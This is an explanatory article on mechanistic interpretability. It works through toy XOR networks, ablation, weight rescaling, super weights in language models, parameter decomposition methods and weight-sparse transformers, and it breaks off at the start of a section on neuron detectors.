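# Explaining a neural network's decision at different levels, from single weights to the final classification

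## What levels lie between a single weight and a decision?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. Many networks are classifiers, which take an input such as the pixels of a photograph and assign it one label from a fixed set, such as "labrador retriever". A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers inside the network, adjusting them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people therefore specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out what a network has learned by studying its internal workings.

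Explanations of a network's decision work at different levels, depending on how large their units are. The lowest level is arithmetic on single weights, the numbers fixed by training. The next describes how strongly each neuron fires. Above that come the pattern of activity across a whole layer, then a procedure that several layers carry out together, and finally the classification task and the network's answer to it. (The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a similar set of three levels for brains and computers.) All five descriptions can be true of the same decision, but they are not equally informative. Someone who knows every weight can work out the answer for any input, but the answers alone are not enough to work out the weights, or even the procedure.

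### The forward pass

The smallest working part of a network is the neuron, also called a unit. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, define it in two steps. The neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products, together with one extra number called the bias:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

The neuron then passes the sum z through a non-linear function, and the result is its activation. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

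In the textbook's example, a neuron has weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. On the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1), the sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87, which ReLU leaves unchanged. With a bias of −0.5, the sum would be −0.13 and the activation would be 0. Weights and biases are fixed after training, but activations depend on the input, so a neuron with zero activation on one photograph may have a high activation on another.

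Neurons are arranged in layers. Every neuron in a layer receives the activations of the layer before it, so the weights of a whole layer form a table, or matrix, W, and its biases form a list b. The layer's activations are then ReLU(W·a + b), where a is the list of incoming activations. The forward pass computes this for the first layer, feeds the result into the second, and so on up to the output. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Without the non-linear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because multiplying by two matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by one.

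The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Jurafsky and Martin give the logits 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1, which become probabilities of roughly 0.055, 0.090, 0.007, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.010, so the classifier chooses the fifth class. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and an explanation of the choice can use the logits directly.

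### Language models as classifiers

Language models also classify. They write text one token at a time, and choosing each token is a classification in which the classes are all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. A token is a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a word. For example, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) show in *Understanding Large Language Models* that a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a language model in this way, as a function that takes any string of text and returns one number for each symbol that could come next.

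Nearly all current language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe in terms of the residual stream. Each token in the text has a vector, a list of numbers that at first represents the token and its position. As the vector passes through the layers, each component reads from it and adds its output back, so the stream at any point is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all earlier components.

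Attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) add to the stream. An attention head brings in information from the current and earlier positions in the text. It compares the current token's vector with the vectors at those positions, gives each position a share of attention based on how well they match, and adds up transformed versions of the vectors in those proportions. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", a head working at "it" might draw mainly on "chicken" and "road", either of which the pronoun could refer to. An MLP is a small network of the kind described above, with one hidden layer, and it processes each position separately. The neurons of a transformer are the hidden units of its MLPs. In the original transformer, the stream had 512 numbers per token and each MLP had 2,048 hidden units. Large models stack 96 or more blocks of attention and MLP.

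At the top, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream at the last position into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. If the text so far is "Thanks for all the", one of these logits is for "fish". The program then picks the token with the highest logit or samples one from the softmax probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

### Network A at five levels

The levels are easier to see in a network with two hidden neurons than in a transformer, which is far too large to follow by hand. The small network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and classifies them as the same or different. Logicians call this task exclusive or (XOR).

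A single neuron cannot do this task. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved this in 1969 for the perceptron, a simple unit that outputs 1 when its weighted sum, including a bias b, is above 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. The input 00 must give 0, so b is at most 0. The inputs 10 and 01 must give 1, so w1 + b and w2 + b are both above 0, and so is their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b. Because b is at most 0, subtracting one b cannot make this sum smaller, so w1 + w2 + b is also above 0. The unit therefore outputs 1 on 11, where the output should be 0. *Learning Internal Representations*, an early text on hidden units, attributes the difficulty to the inputs that overlap least having to receive the same answer. It adds that the problem would disappear if the network had a third input that was 1 exactly when the first two were both 1.

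Network A makes that third input for itself. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

If y is above 0.5, the answer is "different"; otherwise it is "same". This is equivalent to giving "different" the logit y and "same" a constant logit of 0.5, then choosing the class with the higher logit, with ties going to "same". The weights come from a deep-learning textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues and are reproduced by Jurafsky and Martin, whose version also applies ReLU to the output. The added ReLU makes no difference on these four inputs.

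| Input (x1 x2) | Sum in h1 | Sum in h2 | h1 | h2 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | different |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | different |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | same |

At the level of weights, a sum explains the network's answer to 11. Both inputs reach h1 with a weight of 1, so h1 is 2. They reach h2 with the same weights, but a bias of −1 reduces h2 to 1. The output weights are 1 and −2, so y = 2 − 2 = 0. This calculation is complete, but it doesn't show what any of the numbers are for.

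At the neuron level, each of the two hidden units has its own function. The activation of h1 is the number of inputs that are on. The unit h2 fires only when both inputs are on, so its output is the missing third input from *Learning Internal Representations*.

The two activations together form the layer pattern, written (h1, h2). The four inputs produce the patterns (0,0), (1,0), (1,0) and (2,1). So 01 and 10 become the same point, and no later layer can separate them, because the information about which of the two inputs was on is lost. This task doesn't need that information. Jurafsky and Martin point to this merger as the reason the output neuron can succeed. In the plane of h1 and h2, the straight line h1 − 2·h2 = 0.5 separates (1,0) from the other two points, but no straight line in the plane of the original inputs can separate 01 and 10 from 00 and 11.

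Described as a procedure, Network A computes "at least one, but not both". The hidden layer computes the two conditions and the output combines them. In a larger network, researchers would call the connected parts that carry out such a procedure a circuit. At the top level, the whole description is that the network performs exclusive or.

### Network B, with the same answers

Network B has the same layout and different weights:

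h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

| Input (x1 x2) | Sum in h1 | Sum in h2 | h1 | h2 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| 01 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | different |
| 10 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | different |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |

In Network B, h1 fires when the first input is on without the second, and h2 fires when the second is on without the first. The output adds them, so the procedure is "the first without the second, or the second without the first". For inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the layer patterns are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (0,0). Network B therefore gives 00 and 11 the same pattern and 01 and 10 different ones, the reverse of Network A. Yet the two networks produce the same score and the same answer for every input, as the last two columns of the tables show.

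The difference doesn't affect the answer on any of the four permitted inputs, but it does when both inputs are 0.5. In Network A, the sum in h1 is 1 and the sum in h2 is 0, so y is 1 and the answer is "different". In Network B, everything cancels and the answer is "same". A reader couldn't predict this from a description of the task alone.

Networks A and B, which share one behaviour, have hand-picked weights and a tidy logic. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) instead studied small networks trained in the ordinary way on XOR. It listed every possible circuit in a network, ran each one without the neurons and connections outside it, and checked which logic gates each successful circuit could be computing. In one network, the search found 85 different circuits that got every answer right, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit. That makes some 45,000 accounts (85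 times 535.8) of how a single network worked, all compatible with its answers. This is an undercount, since the search did not consider gates spread over several neurons. The paper found no agreed criterion for choosing among the accounts. Matching the outputs is therefore not enough to show which procedure a network's activations carry out.

### Two senses of "nested"

It is natural to say that the levels are nested, but the word covers two relations that are easy to run together.

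Levels can be defined by the relation of part to whole. A weight belongs to a neuron, a neuron to a layer and a layer to the network. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, takes this picture from the philosophy of science, where a mechanism consists of components that are often mechanisms themselves. A network that recognises faces may have components that respond to eyes, ears and noses, each made of simpler components. The lowest level in the hierarchy depends on practical interest. Every weight is physically stored as electric charge in a memory chip, but describing that charge would not help explain why the network labelled a photograph "labrador".

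The other relation is between a detailed description and a summary of it. Summarizing replaces many fine-grained states with fewer coarse ones and so ignores some differences, which is called coarse-graining. In Network A, the patterns (2,1) and (0,0) both give the answer "same", so the answer alone doesn't show which pattern occurred. The answer is a description of what the whole network did that omits almost all the detail, rather than a larger component than h1.

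Networks A and B show how much the two relations can differ. Both networks have two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output, and connections in the same places. A summary of their logic distinguishes them, but a diagram of their parts without the numbers would not.

Researchers can also summarize the same part of a network in several ways, each of which leaves out different information. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) shows this for GoogLeNet, an image classifier that runs the same detectors at every position in a picture. The activations of one hidden layer form a cube, with two dimensions for position and one for the type of detector. If researchers add up the cube by position, they learn which region of the photograph mattered but not what the network found there. If they add it up by detector, they learn that a floppy-ear detector contributed to "labrador retriever" but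 not where the ear was. Keeping every neuron separate preserves both kinds of information but leaves tens of thousands of numbers to read. As a compromise, the paper uses an algorithm to find groups of positions and detectors that tend to be active together. There are far fewer groups than neurons, but researchers have to find new groups for each image.

A network can discard information, and so can a person describing it. Network A discards the difference between 01 and 10 by giving them the same pattern. Someone who says that h1 stands for "at least one" discards the difference between the inputs where h1 is 1 and the input where it is 2. Writing a layer's activations as a vector discards no information from the separate activations.

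In Network A, the convenient summaries happen to correspond to single neurons, but this is rare in trained networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes that neurons, parameters and attention heads often do not correspond to any clear function, which is why researchers look for coarser units spread over many parts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the choice of unit is itself a hypothesis. A method can give neat results for neurons without showing that the network's computation is organised by neurons.

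### Observing a part and intervening on it

The data in the two tables of activations comes from observing the networks as they run. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) call this observation-based analysis and contrast it with intervention-based analysis, in which researchers change the network's input or something inside the network and observe the effect. The simplest intervention on a component is ablation, which means removing the component, usually by setting its activation to 0, and running the network again.

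| Neuron set to 0 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | same | different | different | same |
| h1 in Network A | same | same | same | same |
| h2 in Network A | same | different | different | different |
| h1 in Network B | same | different | same | same |
| h2 in Network B | same | same | different | same |

The two networks behave identically when intact, but removing a hidden unit shows that they compute the answer differently. Without h2, Network A loses the "but not both" condition and outputs "different" whenever at least one input is on. Without h1, it has nothing left that could raise the score. Network B loses one of its two cases and keeps the other, whichever unit is removed.

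Observation alone can mislead, because a network may contain information that doesn't affect its output. Suppose Network A had a third hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1), connected to the output with a weight of 0. The layer pattern would now differ between 01 and 10, and anyone could read x1 exactly from the activations, but ablating h3 would not change the output for any input. Hu and colleagues describe the same problem in real systems. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people actually categorise the object. Language networks can also encode grammatical properties that their task does not require.

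Ablation can mislead when parts of a network are redundant. If Network A had a second copy of h2, also with an output weight of −2, its score on 11 would be 2 − 4 = −2, still "same". Ablating either copy would change the score to 0, which also gives "same". Ablating one at a time would therefore suggest that neither copy matters, but ablating both would make the network get 11 wrong. Large networks show a similar but messier effect. After researchers ablate attention heads in a language model, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues compare this with experiments on zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, while permanently destroying it causes a deficit from which the birds recover. In both cases, the measured effect combines what the part did with how the rest of the system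 reacted to its absence.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed part. Some researchers use a neuron's average activation instead of 0. Over the four inputs h2 averages 0.25, and fixing it at that value changes the scores of Network A to −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Only 11 now scores above the threshold, so the network detects "both", whereas with h2 set to 0 it detected "at least one". The difference is partly an accident of where the threshold lies, since two of the scores fall exactly on it.

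A clean effect shows that a part matters, but not what it does. Ablating h1 in Network A makes every answer "same", which fits equally well with h1 registering "at least one input is on" and with h1 counting inputs. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation and deriving a prediction that a rival account would not share. With h2 removed, y equals h1, so the score would be the same on 01 and 11 if h1 merely registered "at least one", but twice as high on 11 if h1 counted. The scores are 1 and 2, so h1 counts. "At least one, but not both" is still a fair summary of how Network A reaches its answers, but it holds because the output treats the two counts alike once h2 has had its effect. Testing that properly takes a more delicate intervention than deletion, such as giving h1 the value it has on a different input.

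## What can be read from the weights?

Network A's weights fix every answer it gives, but a different set of weights would produce the same answers in the same way. Take the neuron h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Multiply its incoming weights and its bias by 10, and its outgoing weight of −2 by 0.1:

h2 = ReLU(10·x1 + 10·x2 − 10)
y = h1 − 0.2·h2

On the input 11, h2 is now 10 instead of 1, but its weight into the output neuron is a tenth of what it was, so y is still 2 − 2 = 0. On the other three inputs, h2 stays at 0. The score is unchanged for any input because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z) whenever c is positive.

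Any ReLU neuron allows this rescaling, so a weight of 10 is not necessarily more important than a weight of 1. Rescaling does preserve the sign of each weight and the product of the weights along a path. The product along the path from x1 through h2 to the output is 1 × −2 = −2 before the change and 10 × −0.2 = −2 after it. Many transformers use smoother functions than ReLU, for which the rescaling is not exact, but their attention heads can be rescaled in a similar way. A head computes a query from the current token's vector and a key from each vector it might attend to, then multiplies the query by each key. Doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves these products unchanged.

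The order of the neurons is arbitrary too. Swapping h1 and h2, together with their weights, gives the same network with different labels. A layer of 2,048 neurons has 2,048! possible orders, a number almost 5,900 digits long. A weight's position in its matrix therefore has no shared meaning across trained networks.

Even with the scale and order fixed, a weight's role depends on the neighbouring weights. The weight from x1 to h1 is 1 in both Network A and Network B. In Network A it helps count the inputs that are on, while in Network B it helps detect when the first input is on and the second is off. The roles differ because the weight from x2 to h1 is 1 in Network A and −1 in Network B.

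In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how often a single weight in a language model has a meaning that can be written down. They set one MLP weight at a time to 0, found where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had another language model propose short rules describing those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text.

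In two ordinary models, 13.2% and 12.0% of the sampled weights passed the test on the text used to come up with the rules. On ten fresh samples, only 1.5% and 0.4% passed reliably, so most of the apparent meanings were accidents of the original sample. The test was also lenient because it checked only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Exceptions

Weights are easier to read when one end of the connection has a known meaning. In the first layer of an image classifier, each weight connects a neuron to the red, green or blue value of a pixel, so researchers can display a neuron's incoming weights as a small picture of the pattern it responds to. Rescaling the neuron changes only the picture's contrast. At the output end, the weight of −2 from h2 to y means each unit of h2 lowers the score for "different" by 2. A transformer's unembedding contains a list of weights for each token,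 and adding a positive multiple of that list to the final residual stream raises the token's logit.

A much stranger exception is the super weight, a single parameter whose removal wrecks an entire language model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one in Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. They measured the damage by average accuracy on a set of tests and by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token.

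| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy (%) | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70.11 | 5.67 |
| super weight set to 0 | 35.14 | 1,211.11 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to 0 | 69.22 | 6.08 |
| super weight set to 0, its large activation restored | 50.09 | 720.57 |

The super weight sits in the down projection of an early MLP, the matrix that maps the hidden activations back to the residual stream. It is not the largest weight in the model, but it multiplies an activation that is already unusually large, and the product dominates one entry of the stream. Later layers pass this enormous activation along at the same size and position, whatever the prompt. Restoring the activation by hand recovers only about two-fifths of the lost accuracy, so the weight also acts in other ways.

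Among other effects, the super weight holds down the probability of very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model chose "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues found no more than six super weights in any model they examined.

Later work shows that size alone does not identify these parameters. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models using the locations that Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights from the down projections, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. But Yu and colleagues had searched for activation spikes rather than large weights, so the five unaffected models may have super weights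 that a search by size missed.

In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for activation spikes in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Every model had candidate super weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when Wesel zeroed them.

Super weights may also be a by-product of how people train models. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) recounts how Park and colleagues used a different optimisation method to train a model with 1.4 billion parameters without the usual extreme activations. A single parameter also doesn't always produce the extreme activation by itself. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the extreme activation in Qwen3-4B to one layer, where many unusually large parameters in the normalisation step and the MLP point in matching directions.

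A super weight is of little use for explaining a particular decision. Removing it shows that the model cannot work without it, but the large activation it produces is the same for every prompt, so it cannot explain why the model answered "cold" to one question and something else to the next.

### Reading weights between hidden layers

Most weights connect one hidden neuron to another, so neither end has an obvious meaning. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) identify three barriers to reading them: missing context, indirect connections and the large number of weights. The researchers study InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet.

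A weight between two neurons is just a number until we know what each neuron detects, such as wheels or cars. To find out, researchers use feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. They compare the resulting pictures to the variable names a programmer assigns while reverse-engineering software. For one car neuron, the weights at different positions show that it responds to windows above wheels. Reading weights this way requires describing the neurons first, so the explanation at the level of weights depends on one at the level of neurons.

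Weights are harder to interpret when the neurons of interest are several layers apart and connected only indirectly. Voss and colleagues multiply the weight matrices in between, ignoring the non-linear steps, and call the results expanded weights. One neuron in InceptionV1 receives its strongest inputs from several detectors that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones. The expanded weights show that these inputs together detect the absence of colour in the centre of the image patch.

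Ignoring the non-linear steps can also give the wrong answer, as Networks A and B show. In Network A, turning x1 on raises the score by 1 when x2 is off and lowers it when x2 is on, but the expanded weight from x1 to the output is 1·1 + 1·(−2) = −1, which would mean that it always lowers the score. In Network B, the expanded weight is 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0, even though the input affects the output. Voss and colleagues found the same cancellation in neurons that detect boundaries. These neurons respond to fine texture on either side of an edge, with opposite weights for the two sides, so the expanded weights add up to almost zero.

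The number of weights is the hardest obstacle to overcome. Voss and colleagues mostly examine the largest weights, and they don't know how much the many small ones they leave out contribute to the computation. They also factor the weights, replacing many connections with a few shared patterns. Two patterns, one for fine texture and one for smooth areas, account for much of the input to six related neurons. But a pattern may mix unrelated things, and each group of neurons gets its own patterns, which makes the results difficult to combine into an account of the whole network.

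### Splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces

Parameter decomposition looks for a single set of pieces for a whole network, chosen by their effect on its output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix W as a sum:

W ≈ U1·V1ᵀ + U2·V2ᵀ + … + UC·VCᵀ

Each U and each V is a list of numbers, and the product U·Vᵀ is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of nonzero matrix. Given a list of activations a, this matrix multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in V, adds up the products, and outputs U multiplied by the sum. It therefore reads from one direction, V, and writes to one direction, U.

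The first weight matrix in each of the small networks happens to be a single piece:

Network A: U = (1, 1), V = (1, 1)
Network B: U = (1, −1), V = (1, −1)

Network A's piece computes the sum x1 + x2 and sends it to both neurons, which differ only in their biases. Network B's piece computes the difference x1 − x2 and sends it to h1 and its negative to h2. No single weight shows whether a network uses the sum or the difference of its inputs.

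Most matrices must be split into many pieces, and there are infinitely many ways to choose them, so the method needs a criterion for telling useful pieces from arbitrary ones. There may be more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping them.

An earlier method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, made each piece as large as the whole network, which took too much memory for anything but tiny models. It also required researchers to guess in advance how many pieces each input would use. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) replaces the guess with a causal importance for each piece on each input, a number g between 0 and 1 that small auxiliary networks learn to predict. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with importance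 1 stays fully on, while a piece with importance 0 can take any strength from zero to full. Training favors low importances but penalizes any change in the network's output, so a piece should get a high importance only when the output depends on it.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks in this way. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD to GPT-2-small, an early language model, using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. They found pieces in the first MLP that were active only on "obe" and "Bryant" or only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions for one athlete made the original model much less likely to name his sport, with little effect on the other example. Such a small test left open whether the method could decompose a language model across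 ordinary text.

### Why choose the ablations adversarially?

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did decompose a whole small language model, with a stricter method called adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). They require four properties of the parameter components, the pieces into which they divide the weights:

- Parameter faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights. A remainder term makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.
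- Minimality: as few components as possible matter on any one input.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: on any input, every set of components that includes the important ones produces the original output.
- Simplicity: each component does as little as possible. The method uses rank-one pieces and penalises pieces that are important too often, because even a rank-one piece can bundle unrelated computations.

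(Strictly, the rank-one pieces are subcomponents, and several of them can form a larger component. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely needed to group them, so "component" here means a single piece.)

Mechanistic faithfulness is the most demanding of these. A worthless decomposition could pass the easier test of switching off all the unimportant components at once and checking that the output stays the same. For example, a decomposition could have a separate component for every text in the training data, each designed to give the right output on that text by itself, with all the others marked as unimportant there. A leftover component would make the sum come out right. This decomposition would reproduce every output with one active component, but as a lookup table it would show nothing about how the network works. Switching some of the "unimportant" components back on reveals the flaw, because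 they interfere with the output.

A simple test can also give misleading results for pairs of components. If two components cancel each other out, removing either one has an effect, but removing both has none. With the duplicate neurons considered for Network A, removing either one was harmless, but removing both was not. A test must allow any combination of removals to detect both cases.

With thousands of components, it is impossible to test every combination. SPD tests random combinations, which may miss the few that do serious damage. VPD also uses an adversary, an optimisation procedure that adjusts the strengths of the supposedly unimportant components to change the output as much as possible. Training then improves the decomposition against these worst cases.

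### A language model in 10,000 components

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on ordinary text and decomposed the 24 weight matrices other than the embedding and unembedding. They allowed 38,912 components, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) were important at each token.

To check the result, the researchers ran the model using only its components and measured its cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token (lower is better). They also worked out how much of the original training would have given the same score.

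| Components used | Cross-entropy | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all components at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Turning off the unimportant components raises the loss by only about a tenth, but small improvements late in training take a lot of compute, so the gap is much larger when measured as a share of training. By that measure, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a few features from a large dictionary, recovered 10% when researchers substituted it for a single layer of GPT-4. The comparison is rough because training may have been more efficient for one model than the other.

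Many of the components have recognisable roles. In the second attention layer, one key component is active on "it", and one query component is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs. Together they help detect phrases such as "it is". The query and key components typically span several attention heads, so analysing one head at a time would split them up.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the components with transcoders, networks trained to imitate MLP layers using a few active units. At the same sparsity, VPD worsened the model's predictions less. That advantage disappeared when the methods had matching training goals, although VPD still did better on tests that differed from its training. A language model asked to pick out the one example that did not belong with a component's other examples did about as well as it did with ordinary transcoders.

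VPD had a clearer advantage on feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one general feature into many narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components from half the main run's number to four times as many. The number in use, counted slightly differently from the figure above, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the transcoders, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. The components VPD finds therefore seem to depend less on how many are available.

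#### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of components that could produce this prediction, at first allowing all other components to be switched off. The search found six, which form two chains. One starts at "princess" and carries information that the subject is female through the first MLP and the last attention layer. The other starts at "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. With only these six components on, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

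The six components can produce the answer alone, but they fail the adversarial test. When an adversary sets the strengths of the other components, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005. In the full model, other components make other words more likely, and the six do not counteract them. A search with random strengths found 14 components, which failed just as badly. When the search included the adversary, it kept 150 components, and the probability of "her" held at 0.443.

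The short account is still partly true of the original model. Removing one component of the "princess" chain from that model changes its top prediction to "his". For "The prince lost", the adversarial search kept 160 components, 95 of which are also in the princess set at the same positions. The smaller search for that sentence again found six, and running the princess sentence on those six alone gives "his". Bushnaq and colleagues take this as a sign that the model defaults to "his" unless something indicates a woman.

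#### Editing the model by hand

Because each component reads from one direction and writes to another, researchers can change its effect without changing when it is active. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a component that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that raises the logit of "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

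The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common way to retrain a model by learning a small addition to its weights. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it did better than the hand edit on both. The researchers call their example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated components. The example still shows that someone who understood a component could predict the effect of changing it.

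#### What remains unexplained

Bushnaq and colleagues do not consider the model fully understood. Their diagrams of the princess sentence show how strongly components influence one another, but not the function that turns one component's output into the next one's input. In particular, they have not worked out how components combine inside the non-linear function of an MLP.

The decomposition also withstands only a limited attack. The change in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence (which is 0 when two sets of probabilities match), was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation and 40.2 after 320. Complete resistance may not be the right goal, because a strong enough adversary can combine tiny, irrelevant effects from unused components into a large one. But nobody knows how much resistance is enough. The figure of 150 components for "her" therefore depends partly on the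 strength of the adversary, which took four steps in that search, and on how heavily the search penalised extra components.

Bushnaq and colleagues also have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is, so they rely on low rank and infrequent use as stand-ins. They have not yet shown that VPD works on models with far more than 67 million parameters.

### Training with most weights at zero

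Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for better units than single weights in a network that is already trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead tried to train networks whose single weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), they trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to 0. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is not zero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which limits how widely a concept can be spread across neurons.

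They tested the models on 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they removed as much of the network as possible, fixing the removed parts at their average activation. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar overall loss. Removing a circuit and keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance.

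The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The nodes are neurons or individual channels in the attention layers and the residual stream. One neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. A person can follow this decision through nine individual weights. The circuit's four main parts have 41 connections in total, so even in this network most of their weights are outside this circuit.

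In a harder task, the model must decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit for this task averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average and make the model omit the second bracket. Longer lists did cause this mistake, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

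For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and easier to read, but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

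Many weights remain unreadable even after sparse training. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied their test to one of these models, 15% of its non-zero weights passed reliably, as did 9.6% in a sparse model from another project. Those shares are far higher than in ordinary models, but the remaining non-zero weights still had no short rule for when they matter.

A sparse network is also different from the network whose decisions people usually want explained. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. They want the sparse model to carry out the same computation in a form people can read. Their results with bridges are preliminary.

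## What does the activation of one neuron tell us?

In Network A, the neuron h2 has an activation of 1 on the input 11 and 0 on the other three inputs. It fires on 11 because both inputs are on, and this lowers the score for "different" by 2. Without h2, Network A gets 11 wrong, as the ablation table showed.

These answers agree so closely for h2 that they can look like a single answer, but they differ in two of the variations on Network A described earlier. The extra neuron h3 fires but adds nothing to the score. A second copy of h2 lowers the score, but removing it doesn't change any of the network's answers. For years researchers mostly asked when neurons fire, and much of the current disagreement over neurons is about whether that was the right question.

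### Detectors in image classifiers

In 2017 David Bau and colleagues published Network Dissection, a method for labelling the neurons of an image classifier automatically. They used a collection of images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to many different concepts, such as lamps, grass and stripes. For each neuron, they found the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared those regions with the marked regions for every concept, using a measure called intersection over union:

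IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one region

Suppose a neuron's active regions cover 300 pixels, the lamps cover 500, and 200 pixels belong to both. The IoU is 200 ÷ (300 + 500 − 200), or about 0.33. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04, a lenient threshold.

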